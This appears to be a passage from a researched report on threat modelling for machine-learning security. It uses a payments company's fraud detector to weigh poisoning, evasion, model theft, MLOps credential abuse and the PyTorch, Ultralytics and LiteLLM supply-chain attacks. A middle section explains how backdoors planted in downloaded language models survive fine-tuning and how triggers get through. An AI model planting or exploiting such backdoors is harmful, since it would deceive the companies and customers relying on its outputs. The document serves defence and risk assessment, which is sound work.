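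| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic (about 0) | Unrealistic (about 0) | Impractical (about 0) |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable (low) | Solvable (low) | Impractical (about 0) |
| Evasion | Realistic (low) | Realistic (medium) | Impractical (about 0) |

An attack is "realistic" if the attacker can expect reasonable success and a robust model would be an important defence. An "unrealistic" attack is unlikely unless the company is negligent. A "solvable" attack could happen, but the company has effective remedies other than a robust model. An "impractical" attack requires information that would cost the attacker too much to obtain.

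Raff and colleagues based all nine estimates of p on "the scenario and our judgment", not on counts of attacks. Some of their verdicts have partial support. For evasion, they cite experiments in which grey-box attacks succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. Those experiments measure how often attempts succeed, not how often anyone makes them. For inversion, they point to differential privacy, a method that adds randomness so that no single record has much effect on a result. The US Census Bureau, Google, LinkedIn and Microsoft have used it.

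The white-box verdicts depend on the argument that attackers with that much access have easier alternatives. Someone who can secretly alter a medical scan so that a model misses a cancer could probably alter the patient's record instead. This is persuasive for intruders, but less so for people who get the model without breaking in. Raff and colleagues themselves recommend robust methods for one such case, detectors that customers install on their own computers. They also need evidence for two of their assumptions, that an attacker has to change a lot of data to poison a model and that copying a model is hardly cheaper than building one. Their verdict on poisoning depends on the first, and their dismissal of model theft depends on the second.

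### Cheaper protection than a robust model

Raff and colleagues recommend protecting against poisoning with a cryptographic signature for each training record and its label. If anyone later changes either, the signature no longer matches. An attacker would have to alter a record before it is labelled, or get a job as a labeller, and even then the company could return to an older, clean version of the data. At the payments company, signatures would expose an engineer who rewrites stored records but would not stop the shopper who makes small purchases that nobody disputes, because those records are already poisoned when the company signs them.

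A company can make differential privacy protect its training data better by combining rare categories into a single "other" category, so that unusual people stand out less. It can also keep the original data on a computer with no network connection and put hidden marks in the working copy. The marks may help the company identify someone using the stolen data, although they do not prevent theft.

The main advice against evasion is to limit who can get predictions and how long an attack stays useful. A company can require a credit card or a security key before it answers queries, add handwritten rules, and retrain the model regularly so that old attacks stop working. It can also watch for customers whose behaviour makes no sense, such as a translation-service user who appears to live in France but sends text in many language pairs, none including French. Raff and colleagues acknowledge that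 these measures cause honest users some inconvenience.

They also recommend that the company estimate p by checking a random sample of predictions by hand. If it carefully checks 3,000 random payments and finds no attack, it can be about 95% confident that p is below 0.1%. According to the first table in this section's calculation, a p of 0.1% would still justify a loss of 8.6 points if an attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary error. To bring that loss below one point, the company would have to check about 30,000 payments without finding an attack. Even then, the result depends on how well the checkers can recognise an attack.

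### Estimates that can go out of date

Raff and colleagues say that their verdicts describe an average company. They make exceptions for governments, for banks and other financial institutions, and for companies whose models become part of other companies' products. The table of verdicts is therefore least useful to the organizations with the most to lose. The payments company can reasonably count itself as an exception, because anyone who gets past its detector can make money immediately.

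The evidence that real attackers avoid gradients has also changed little since 2022. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the absence of any confirmed case of attackers using gradients, rather than reporting a new search. It adds plausible reasons for that absence, chiefly that outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients and that the detector is not designed to answer their queries.

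An attacker can also search systematically without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could try random changes, measure how the detector responds and keep the changes that work best. Attacks that need few resources can also do limited damage. Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) tested phishing detectors against twelve evasion attacks and found that realistic attempts reduced performance by 3 to 10%, although the most realistic ones had no significant effect on some detectors.

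The most serious difficulty is that p depends on what attacks cost and can change quickly. Suppose a thief needs the twelve days that the solo contestant took in 2021, at €300 a day, and earns €50 from each successful payment. The work costs €3,600, which takes 72 payments to recover. If software reduces the work to half a day, three payments are enough. An attack that hardly anyone thought worthwhile may then attract many people at about the same time, even though the company's model has not changed. The payments company could not predict such a change from last year's audits. Raff and colleagues expect something similar as ordinary security improves and the model becomes the easiest part to attack, and they advise companies to include robustness in their long-term plans.

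## The view that attackers will go through the software and suppliers around the model

Raff and colleagues expect the model to become the easiest part of a system to attack only after ordinary security improves. Until then, a criminal trying to profit from the payments company may do better to steal an engineer's password or tamper with a library the engineers install than to study the fraud detector. People who hold this view treat the model as one file among many. They ask how an intruder could reach that file and the data behind it before asking what the intruder could do with it.

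One version of the argument comes from Evtimov and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research, who had tried to break deployed systems. They found that the flaws often lay in the hand-written code that combined the outputs of several models. Making each model more accurate does not fix such flaws. In one case, a model failed to reject invalid inputs, so later models received inputs outside the range they could handle. An attacker who chooses those inputs can make the whole system fail.

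Suppose the payments company uses a small model to rate each shopper's device and passes the rating to the fraud detector. When a device record arrives empty, the code fills in an average rating so that the checkout doesn't stall. A fraudster can get an average rating every time by blocking the script that collects device records, without fooling either model.

Evtimov and colleagues thought unsophisticated attacks were more likely than computed ones and just as hard to defend against. They also found that the methods for keeping out invalid inputs were more improvised than the models they protected. They based these conclusions on their experience and their full access to one organisation's systems. They did not name the systems, count the flaws, or discuss suppliers or stolen passwords.

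### Intrusion and machine learning in one graph

Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, added ordinary intrusions to the analysis. They object that existing tools for assessing a company's network treat all files alike. Such a tool may record that an intruder could overwrite a file on one server, but not that the file is a training set and that changing it will therefore affect a model on another server.

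They also point out that a production system adds a lot to what a researcher uses. A researcher typically trains on a fixed dataset, on one computer, and carries out each step by hand. In production, a cluster of computers takes in live data, and software retrains and releases models automatically. Bitton and colleagues studied Uber's and Google's platforms and listed fifteen components that an attacker might target, including the registry and a feature store, which is a database of ready-made features.

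To find routes through these components, they extended MulVAL, an open-source program that builds attack graphs. An attack graph consists of facts and rules. Some facts describe the existing network, for instance that a web server runs an outdated program. A rule adds a new fact when certain other facts are all true. If a program on a server has a flaw that outsiders can exploit, and the attacker can reach that server over the network, then the attacker can run code on it. The new fact may meet a condition of another rule, and the chain continues until the attacker reaches the goal. If several rules lead to the same fact, any one of them is enough.

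Under one of the rules Bitton and colleagues added, an attacker with ordinary permission to read the model's file has white-box knowledge of the model. Their rule for evasion by queries has five conditions, while their rule for poisoning with a substitute model has ten, including that the attacker can write to the training data and labels and that the company regularly retrains the model.

The method then puts a number on each route. It multiplies the likelihoods of facts that must hold together. For two alternatives A and B, it uses the formula for independent events,

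P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A)P(B).

The risk of an attack route is its likelihood times its impact. Bitton and colleagues compared two routes for getting an input past an invented company's model. On the first, the attacker only sends queries, with a likelihood of 0.61 and an impact of 0.33, so the risk is about 0.20. On the second, the attacker breaks into a web server (likelihood 0.71), uses it to alter the feature store (0.61) and poisons the model (0.35). The impact is higher, at 0.66, but the risk is only 0.71 × 0.61 × 0.35 × 0.66, or about 0.10. The query attack was therefore the one to deal with first, even under a method designed to include intrusions.

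That ranking depends on the likelihood given to an attack that performs poorly, and the paper is inconsistent about it. The equation gives such an attack 0.71 and one that performs well 0.35, but the worked example uses 0.35 for the poorly performing poisoning attack. The example makes more sense, so the equation is probably a misprint, but with the printed value of 0.71 both routes would have a risk of about 0.20. The likelihoods for ordinary flaws come from a standard score for how complicated a flaw is to exploit, and none of the paper's likelihoods measures how often attacks happen.

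Bitton and colleagues also asked eight experts to compare the features of attacks in pairs. The experts considered access to the deployed model's file the hardest for an attacker to get. In the resulting scores, evasion and model stealing by queries were among the most severe attacks, and poisoning scored fairly low because it requires write access to the training set. If that access is easier to get than the experts thought, poisoning could rank higher.

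### A graph for the fraud detector

Suppose an attacker has stolen the login of one of the thirty people at the payments company who can read the registry, and that all thirty were equally likely to lose theirs. Three of them can also write to the registry. Another twelve can edit the training code, which a program fetches and runs once a month. The table shows what the attacker could do. Its two likelihoods of one half are guesses.

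| Conditions that must hold together | What the attacker gains | Likelihood after one stolen login |
|---|---|---|
| The login can read the registry | A copy of the model | 1 |
| The login belongs to one of the three people who can write to the registry | Write access to the registry | 3/30 = 0.1 |
| The login belongs to one of the twelve who can edit the training code; nobody notices the changed code before it runs (0.5); the training computer holds a password for the registry (0.5) | Write access to the registry | 12/30 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1 |
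| The attacker has write access to the registry; the live service loads whatever file it finds there | The attacker's own model decides on payments | 0.2 |

The last figure is the sum of the probabilities of the two routes to write access, because a single login cannot belong to both groups. Treating the routes as independent would give 0.19. The difference is trivial here, but assuming independence is risky in a large graph, where one stolen password may open many routes at once.

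On these figures, an intruder is five times as likely to be able to copy the model as to replace it. The graph also helps the company choose a defence. A manual review before release does not help if the attacker overwrites the file afterwards. If reviewers sign the approved file with a key kept off the training computer, and the live service refuses unsigned files, an attacker can no longer use either route to write access to replace the model. Signing would not stop someone who uses the changed training code to plant a backdoor, since the reviewers might test and sign the altered model.

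### What a stolen credential permits

IBM's X-Force Red, a team that companies hire to attack them, has tested much of this graph on commercial products. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson examined Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning, BigML and Google's Vertex AI, which companies use to store data and to train and deploy models. They published the full research in January 2025 with MLOKit, a tool that automates the attacks.

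Each of their scenarios starts with a different way of getting valid credentials. For Azure, the attacker tricks a data scientist into approving a login and receives an access token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. The attacker can then download any model the data scientist can reach. For BigML, the attacker finds a key in a public code repository and uses it to download private datasets. BigML's keys don't expire, so one that an employee published by mistake two years ago may still work. For Vertex AI, the attacker gets malware onto an employee's computer, moves from there to an engineer's computer, and steals the tokens the engineer uses to access Google's services.

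Patel and colleagues summarise this research by calling the platforms vulnerable to attackers with valid credentials. "Vulnerable" is a little misleading, because Hawkins and Thompson did not need a flaw in the platforms, which let a thief with a valid login do the same things as an employee. A supplier cannot fix that with a software update, so the company using the platform has to limit what each login can do and watch for unusual downloads. Hawkins and Thompson found few public rules for detecting such misuse.

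*Becoming the trainer*, a later work by Hawkins, extends the attacks to Amazon's SageMaker and to MLflow, an open-source system that many companies use as a registry. He reports that he and his colleagues carried out these attacks in tests for clients. In one, the attacker reaches a data scientist's notebook, a document that mixes code with its results, and finds the MLflow password there in plain text. The attacker then uses the password to copy the models. In another, the attacker edits a project file in the company's code repository. The training system fetches and runs the file, which gives the attacker control of the computer and access to any passwords stored there. This attack is the second route to write access in the fraud detector's graph.

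Hawkins also gives the minimum permissions that some of the attacks on SageMaker require. S3 is the Amazon service that stores the files.

| What the attacker does | Permission needed in SageMaker | Permission needed in S3 |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a model | Read | Read |
| Replaces a model's file | Read | Read and write |
| Takes over a computer that runs notebooks | Full access | None listed |

An attacker can therefore replace a model without having permission to change anything in the machine-learning service itself. If the payments company used SageMaker, its list of three people who can write to the registry might be accurate but still omit everyone who can write to the underlying storage.

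Hawkins calls replacing the file model poisoning, but researchers usually mean something different by the term. The model was stored in pickle, a Python file format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. His replacement file opened a connection as soon as the company's software loaded it, and he could type commands through that connection. The file did not make the model give different answers to chosen inputs. An attacker with the same permissions could presumably upload altered weights instead, though making weights that pass the company's tests takes more work than adding a few lines of code.

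The IBM studies are good evidence for the later steps of the graph but weaker evidence for the first, because they start from stolen credentials. Hawkins lists common places to find credentials, such as shared folders and public repositories, but neither study reports how often attackers succeed. Eight experts may have been right that a model file is hard to get at a company that manages its logins carefully, but at the kind of company Hawkins describes, one password in a notebook is enough to get it.

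### Three poisoned packages

An attacker can also reach a company without targeting it specifically, through the software its engineers install. Most Python programmers use an installer called pip to get their libraries from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public collection to which anyone can upload. Three attacks on machine-learning libraries show different ways attackers can get in.

The first case involved PyTorch, a widely used library for training neural networks, whose developers release an experimental "nightly" version every day. In December 2022 this version depended on a package called torchtriton, which the developers hosted in their own package index. PyTorch reported on 31 December that someone had uploaded a different package to PyPI under the same name, which required no break-in. When pip found the name in both places, it installed the PyPI package, so people who installed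 the nightly version on Linux with pip between 25 and 30 December got the wrong one. Users of the stable version were not affected.

The package contained a program that ran when a user's code loaded triton, which PyTorch did not do by default. The program collected the computer's name, the user's name and the environment variables, which are settings where programmers often keep passwords. It also took the keys for logging in to other computers and up to 1,000 files from the user's home folder, and sent everything to an outside server. According to Wiz (2022), a security company, the package's creator denied any malicious intent and claimed to have deleted the data. Whatever the intent, the program was badly suited to stealing models, because it skipped files of 99,999 bytes or more and the weights of most neural networks are far larger.

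Two years later, an attacker got into the release process of Ultralytics, a library for recognising objects in images. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the attack to the project's automated workflow on GitHub. The attacker tampered with a cache of files that the workflow reuses when it builds a release, and the workflow then built and published two malicious versions. PyPI's staff could establish this quickly because the workflow leaves a signed record of how it produced each release. The attacker later uploaded two more malicious versions directly, without such a record, using an old access token that the project no longer needed but had never cancelled.

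In *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer*, Schulz, Tracey and colleagues (2024) found that the malicious code installed XMRig, a program that uses the victim's computer to earn cryptocurrency. A machine-learning library suits this purpose because many of its users have powerful computers. The first malicious version was available from 20:51 on 4 December until 09:15 the next morning, according to Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024).

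The third attack began when attackers compromised Trivy, a tool that scans software for security flaws. LiteLLM is a library through which programs send requests to language models from many providers, and its developers used Trivy to check their releases. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the compromise exposed a token for uploading new versions of LiteLLM. On 24 March 2026 the attackers used the token to publish two malicious versions. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code looked for database passwords, keys for logging in to other computers, and credentials for Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services.

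PyPI counts more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions and puts the time from upload to quarantine at 2 hours and 32 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* gives about 40 minutes, as do the company's founders in *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026). The longer time is more plausible. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so 40 minutes would account for only 68,000 downloads, even if every installation fetched the newest version. Neither download figure gives the number of victims, because automated systems often install the same library many times a day.

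None of these attacks depended on a model. The Ultralytics attacker used the victims' computing power, while the code in the other two collected credentials and files. LiteLLM's attackers also targeted software outside AI. Datadog Security Labs attributes the LiteLLM attack to a campaign that had already compromised several other software projects and reached telnyx, a library for telephone services, three days later. PyPI describes the campaign as a cycle in which the attackers use stolen tokens to publish more malicious packages, which steal more tokens.

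However, LiteLLM's attackers sought the kind of cloud credentials that Hawkins's scenarios require. If one of the payments company's data scientists had installed the malicious version on the morning of 24 March, the attackers could have received a login that let them copy the fraud detector or, with the right permissions, replace it. The published accounts establish that attackers can get such credentials in bulk, and Hawkins showed what an expert can do with them. A company has to consider an attack that combines the two possible, but the accounts of these three attacks do not describe anyone using the credentials on a model.

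Fairly simple measures would have protected many victims. LiteLLM reports that its official Docker image, a ready-made installation, was safe because it specified an exact version of each library. PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of LiteLLM installations fetch whatever version is latest. It recommends a lock file, which records the exact versions and a checksum for each, and a delay of perhaps three days before installing anything new. A three-day delay would have kept out the malicious versions of Ultralytics and LiteLLM, which disappeared within hours. It would have helped less with torchtriton, which stayed up for about five days. Also, people who install nightly versions do so because they don't want to wait. PyPI warns that a delay can hold up urgent security fixes too.

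### Backdoors in downloaded models

Companies install models as well as libraries. A company may download a model that somebody else has trained and fine-tune it, which means training it further on the company's own data. The supplier can tamper with such a model in two ways.

One way to tamper with a model is to hide code in its file, as Hawkins did. Hawkins and Thompson mention an attack in which more than 100 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, contained code that gives an outsider control of the computer. The code runs as soon as someone loads the file, so the attack works whatever the model is for. The other way is to plant a backdoor in the weights. A file format that stores only numbers, such as safetensors, prevents the first kind of tampering but not the second.

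A backdoor in the weights demands much more of the attacker, starting with getting the victim to choose that model. Suppose the payments company wants a language model to judge whether a payment is legitimate from the notes that shoppers leave for the courier. The attacker can publish a model with a backdoor, but it competes with many others and has to perform well enough on ordinary notes for the company to pick it. Uploading it under a name that resembles a popular one might help, and stealing a trusted supplier's password would help more. It is still hard to make a particular company choose the model, but an attacker who will accept any victim can wait until someone does.

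The backdoor must then survive fine-tuning. A very simple model shows why it might. Let x be the ordinary features of a note and let t be 1 if the note contains the trigger, an odd phrase that honest shoppers never write, and 0 otherwise. The model computes

s = w · x + bt

and turns s into a probability σ(s) that the payment is legitimate. The attacker has made b large, so any note with the trigger looks legitimate. In fine-tuning, the company changes each weight in proportion to the gradient of the error. With the usual measure of error, and with y = 1 for a legitimate payment and y = 0 for fraud, the gradient for b is

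(σ(s) − y) t.

No note in the company's data contains the trigger, so t is always 0, and so is the gradient. The gradient therefore never changes b, however long the company trains. Many training programs also shrink all weights slightly at each step, but with a learning rate of 0.00002 and a decay setting of 0.01, which are ordinary values for fine-tuning, 10,000 steps reduce b by only about 0.2%.

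In a real network, the weights that respond to the trigger phrase also process ordinary words, so fine-tuning changes them and may weaken the backdoor. The company may also replace the model's last layer, which turns the network's internal calculations into an answer. If the attacker published a general language model, it had no "legitimate" answer when they planted the backdoor. They can make the trigger produce an unusual internal pattern, but the company's own training determines which answer that pattern leads to. An attacker who publishes a finished fraud classifier has an easier task, because a company that keeps the last layer also keeps the answer the attacker intended.

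Finally, the trigger has to reach the model while it is in use. A shopper can write anything in a note to the courier, but the company's software might convert the note to lower case, remove unusual symbols or cut it off after fifty characters, and any of these could destroy the trigger. The attacker must also find out who uses the model. A thief could try the trigger at hundreds of shops with little effort, but an outsider could not use a backdoor that responds to something only employees enter.

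The probabilities of these conditions multiply. To take invented numbers, if a given company has a 1% chance of choosing the model, the backdoor survives half the time and the trigger gets through half the time, the attacker has a 0.25% chance of succeeding against that company. Among 10,000 similar companies, there would still be about 25 victims. A downloaded backdoor therefore suits an attacker who doesn't mind which companies they hit. Even that attacker might prefer code hidden in the model file, because it runs as soon as someone loads the model.

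### What remains after the intruder has gone

Much of this is ordinary computer security, so a company has little need for a separate machine-learning threat model if it only wants to keep intruders out. For example, PyPI advises developers, whether or not they work on machine learning, to protect their accounts with a second login step, use tokens that expire quickly and review each release.

LiteLLM told users affected by the intrusion to replace every credential on their affected machines and to check those machines for a particular file. If a company does this thoroughly, the attacker loses access, but anything the attacker has already changed in the company's models or data remains changed.

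An intruder at the payments company might relabel a few thousand fraudulent payments as "legitimate" in March. Since the company trains on the past year's payments on the first of each month, those labels go into twelve successive models, from April to the following March. Replacing passwords in April would not correct the labels. The company could restore an earlier copy of the data, but it would first have to know that someone altered the labels and roughly when. A wrong label among millions of plausible ones is usually harder to notice than a missing file or a strange program.

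Altered weights would disappear sooner if the company trained each new model from scratch. If it instead starts each one from the previous month's weights, a backdoor could carry over for the same reason that it can survive fine-tuning. Evtimov and colleagues also note that other programs often depend on the old model's particular outputs, so engineers have to keep it running beside the new one until they have collected enough new data. Known flaws could therefore persist for a long time in the systems the researchers examined.

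Theft of the weights is even harder to undo, because the company cannot take the copy back. Hawkins gives the example of fraud detection, where a stolen model helps attackers design inputs that evade the detector. Evtimov and colleagues write that attackers without the weights usually need many more queries. The intruder would also need the code that computes the features, but a stolen login that opens the registry may well open the code repository too. The copy then loses its value only as retraining changes the detector.

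It is therefore more reasonable to plan for an attacker with white-box access than it would be if attackers could learn the weights only through queries. But intruders may not use this access against the model. Raff and colleagues argue that they have easier options, and the argument is fairly strong for a payments company, where a login that opens the model may also open a database of card numbers. A thief can sell card numbers the same day, but would have to do a good deal of work to make money from a copy of the fraud detector. After credentials leak, the company should first find out what data the attackers took. It should also compare the live model and the stored labels with copies from before the leak, because changing passwords will not reveal whether someone altered the model or the labels.

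## What companies let outsiders see and change

An intruder with a stolen login can use whatever that login opens. Other outsiders have only the access that a company gives them, which it usually decides for business reasons. The payments company, for example, shows shops a score because shops want one. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners. Those who considered an attack irrelevant often said that the way they used or deployed their model made the attack infeasible. In the later survey of 271 practitioners, Grosse and colleagues asked what outsiders could reach, to learn how often companies meet the conditions that attacks require.

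### Who answered, and about what

The team recruited participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and online communities for people who build models. They did not pay participants or send the questionnaire to people who said they worked only with tools such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question. About half (51.7%) had models in production, and 34% worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees. Only 13 people (4.8%) worked in finance and insurance, so the results may not be typical of payments companies.

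Each participant described one project of their choice. For each of the training data, weights, run-time inputs and outputs, they could answer that third parties had access, that it was "under access control" or that it was "not accessible at all". They also estimated how much of their training data came from public sources and how many answers a third party could request over the model's entire life. Educated guesses were enough for these amounts.

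Shops need an account to see the fraud detector's scores, so an engineer at the payments company would probably answer "under access control" for them. Because the survey groups clients with employees, its figures for third parties would then exclude the shops.

### Many companies allow queries, few share data or weights

The most common arrangement, reported by 32.8% of participants, lets outsiders send inputs and see the outputs. Another 25.1% gave outsiders no access. For 7.4%, outsiders can send inputs but not see the outputs, as when someone applies for a loan and only the bank's clerk sees the model's score. Other combinations were rare. Outsiders had access to everything except the weights for 2.6% of participants, everything except the training data for 1.8%, and all four components for another 1.8%.

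These percentages are of all 271 participants, but 68 of them (25.1%) skipped at least one of the four questions. Among the 203 who answered all four, the three main arrangements account for about 44%, 33% and 10%. This correction assumes that people who skipped a question resemble those who answered, which may be wrong if some skipped it because the answer was embarrassing.

The next table shows how many participants met the conditions for each attack.

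| Attack | What outsiders must have access to | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Training data | 6.6% |
| Backdoor planted through the data | Training data and run-time inputs | 4.7% |
| White-box evasion | Weights and run-time inputs | 4.1% |
| Black-box evasion | Run-time inputs, without the weights | 34.6% |
| Model stealing | Run-time inputs and outputs | 35.3% |
| Membership inference | Run-time inputs and outputs | 37.3% |
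| Attribute inference | Weights | 4.8% |

Attacks that need only queries were therefore possible against about a third of the participants' projects, and attacks that need the weights or the training data against 4 to 7%. This difference is more reliable than the exact figures. For example, white-box evasion was possible against 11 participants' projects, and even if the participants had been a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 7%.

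The figures in the first two rows may be too high, because the question was whether outsiders could access the training data, not whether they could change it. A company that publishes its dataset would count as giving access, but someone who downloads a copy cannot poison the original. For 4.1% of participants, outsiders who could query the model could also get the model itself, so copying it through queries would be pointless.

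These results give a company preparing for the most likely outsiders a reason to start with queries. The survey covers only what companies knowingly give away, so it does not refute Kerckhoffs's principle.

Grosse and colleagues found no significant correlation between knowledge of AI security and any form of access. Because they ran 56 tests, they set a strict threshold for significance. The weakest correlation that passed was 0.23, so they could easily have missed a smaller effect.

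### What comes in from outside

A company can deny outsiders access to its training data and still train on public material that outsiders wrote. Among participants whose training data outsiders could not access, 47.1% used no public data. But about 42% took at least 1% of their data from public sources, and 10% took more than three quarters. More experienced companies tended to use less public data.

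The public share of the training data is only an upper limit on what one attacker can change. If a company collects a tenth of its training images from the web, someone who uploads doctored photographs controls a small part of that tenth, and the company may discard some of them. Grosse and colleagues did not find out how companies check public data.

Many more participants could be attacked through third-party models. Almost half (48.1%) fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, about ten times as many as the 4.7% who met the conditions for a backdoor planted directly in the data. Only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. Most participants (88.8%) also built their models with open-source code, and attackers reached users of PyTorch and Ultralytics through this kind of software. This supports the view that companies should look at their suppliers first, although the survey did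 not measure how often a supplier's model or code is malicious.

Fine-tuning also makes the figures on access to weights harder to interpret. A company that fine-tunes a published model can truthfully answer that nobody outside can get its weights, but an attacker who learns which model the company started from can download that model and use it as a substitute.

### Published attacks beside reported access

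Access is often a matter of degree, so Grosse and colleagues also compared their participants' estimates with the amounts that published attacks require. They took these requirements from literature reviews by Cinà and colleagues on poisoning and backdoors, Mahmood and colleagues on black-box evasion, and Oliynyk and colleagues on model stealing. For poisoning and backdoors, they used the share of training data that comes from public sources as a proxy for the share an attacker can change.

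The table's third column gives the share of participants whose answer fell in the same range as the attack's requirement. The last column, calculated from the same answers, gives the share who allowed at least as much as the attack requires.

| What the attack requires | Published attacks | Participants in this range | Participants who allow at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing more than 30% of training data | 3 poisoning | Under 30.3% | At most 28.6% |
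| Changing 10–30% | 13 poisoning, 20 backdoor | Under 10.7% | At most 28.6% |
| Changing less than 10% | 1 poisoning, 12 backdoor | 20.4% | 28.6–49.0% |
| More than 100,000 queries | 10 model stealing | 1.1% | 15.6–16.7% |
| 1,000–100,000 queries | 1 evasion, 16 model stealing | 7.4% | 16.7–24.1% |
| 100–1,000 queries | 8 evasion, 9 model stealing | 4.8% | 24.1–28.9% |
| Fewer than 100 queries | 2 evasion, 5 model stealing | 15.5% | 28.9–44.4% |

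A further 30.3% of participants used no public training data. For queries, 36.5% allowed none and 15.6% set no limit. About a fifth skipped each question (20.7% on data, 19.1% on queries).

Judging by the third column, researchers have mostly studied situations that rarely occur. Most poisoning papers study attacks that change 10 to 30% of the data, but fewer than 10.7% of participants allowed changes in that range. Eight of the eleven evasion papers study attacks that need 100 to 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants allowed that number. Companies tended to allow either very few queries or an unlimited number.

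But the number of queries an attack needs is a minimum. If it takes 500 queries to find an input that fools a model, the attack is also possible where the company allows 5,000 or sets no limit. The participants who allowed at least 1,000 queries make up 24.1%, and some of the 4.8% in the range below would also allow 500. About a quarter of the projects therefore allow enough queries for the attack, five times as many as in the matching range alone. Grosse and colleagues make the same point in their discussion, where they estimate that a black-box evasion attack with fewer than 100 queries could target 28.8 to 44.4% of the models. This agrees with the last row apart from rounding.

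The same reasoning applies to data. For an attack that changes 5% of the training set, Grosse and colleagues give 20.4% if they count only the matching range, or 40.6% if they count everyone with at least 5%. On the second count, the answers in the table allow any figure from 28.6% to 49.0%. All of these figures are based on the assumption that an attacker can change every public record the company uses.

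The questionnaire's answer options affect the comparison in two ways. The printed options for public training data jump from "10%-15%" to "25%-50%", so a participant with 20% had no suitable answer. This gap is in the middle of the range most poisoning papers assume, which may partly explain why so few participants appear in that range. The team also marks its figures for the two highest ranges as estimates because its options did not match the papers' categories.

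*Towards more Practical Threat Models in AI Security* (Grosse, 2024), a set of slides on the survey, gives the papers' query figures "per attack point", meaning for each input the attacker wants the model to misclassify. Participants gave a total for the model's entire life. An attacker who needs 500 queries per payment and has 1,000 in all can therefore get only two payments through. The last column is too optimistic for an attacker who wants to repeat the attack.

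### Too generous, but still possible

Researchers often have good reason to give an attacker more power than a real one would have. A team testing whether poisoning can work at all may change 20% of the data so that any effect is easy to see. If the attack succeeds, the team has shown that changing 20% is enough, but it hasn't tested whether 2% would also work. A company whose attackers could change 2% therefore learns very little about its own risk from such a paper and cannot conclude that it is safe. Later experiments with much smaller amounts of poisoned data are better evidence for that company.

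The number of queries an attack needs also varies from one input to the next. A paper may allow 500 queries per image although some images need only 50. An attacker who can make only a few queries can give up on difficult inputs and concentrate on easy ones, and a fraudster who doesn't mind which payment gets through has good reason to do this. The attack then succeeds less often than in the paper but is still possible.

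Grosse and colleagues conclude that research assumes too much in attackers' favor, but also that all six types of attack they studied are possible in practice. These conclusions are compatible because the first is about typical experiments, while the second requires only that some companies meet the basic conditions. Neither establishes how likely an attack is to work. The team asked participants how secret their features were and how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and were not useful.

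Other differences could help or hinder an attacker. About 53% of participants had models with 10 to 1,000 features, which gives an attacker fewer values to change than the 3,072 in a CIFAR-10 image. The team knows of no thorough study of such models with large training sets. Also, 37.8% of participants worked with a subject expert, such as a doctor, and an attacker might need similar expertise to know which changes are plausible.

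### What the survey leaves out

Self-reports show what practitioners believe outsiders can reach, which may be less than what outsiders can reach. A direct way to measure exposure is to scan the internet for systems that respond. SentinelOne's *Silent Brothers* describes such a scan, which the security companies SentinelOne and Censys ran for Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computers. They found 175,000 servers reachable from the internet, and 48% of these could use tools, for instance to run code, according to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*. A scan counts only exposed servers, so it cannot give the share of companies that expose a model. It also cannot show which owners intended to expose their servers.

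The figures don't include insiders, such as the thirty people who can read the payments company's registry, or intruders with a stolen login. Grosse and colleagues accept that real exposure may be higher than their figures.

Some bias could run the other way, raising the number of participants who reported no access. Nearly half did not say that they had models in production, and nobody outside a company can query a model that it is still developing. However, the team found no significant correlation between access and how far a company had progressed with AI.

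The survey is also old for a fast-moving field. Its fieldwork ended in July 2023, before products based on language models had spread widely, and its recruitment excluded many companies that now use AI without building models. In the UK government's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, only 21% of businesses developed machine learning in-house. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports that a third of AI applications come from third parties, up from 17% in 2022. A company that rents a model doesn't hold the weights, so it can't leak them, and attackers' access to them depends on the supplier.

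For such a company, a list of attacks on models may be of little use. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (2026) reports on a small firm that tried three methods of threat modelling. Its staff rated the method that lists models among the main points of attack lower for practical usefulness, possibly because the firm bought its language models as a service. Suppliers of the most capable models give little more than query access, even to outsiders they invite to test them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside evaluators rarely or never receive the training data or the models' internals.

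No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the questions about access. For *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed only 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. They asked mainly about the professionals' experience and how worried they were about attacks.

More recent surveys on the use of third-party models give mixed results. In McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI*, 63% of respondents' organisations used an open-source model. Gülen (2025), in *McKinsey*, gives the sample as 700 technology leaders. SaaStr's *The Builders Economy* (2026) reports a survey by the investment firm ICONIQ in which 58% of companies building AI products fine-tuned or otherwise customised their models. Outlook Business' *More than 95% Working Professionals in US, UK & EU Use AI* reports a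 survey in which most teams bought access to models through an interface instead of building or fine-tuning their own. The surveys differ in their respondents and questions, so none of them can replace the 48.1% from 2023.

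## How much training data an attacker must control

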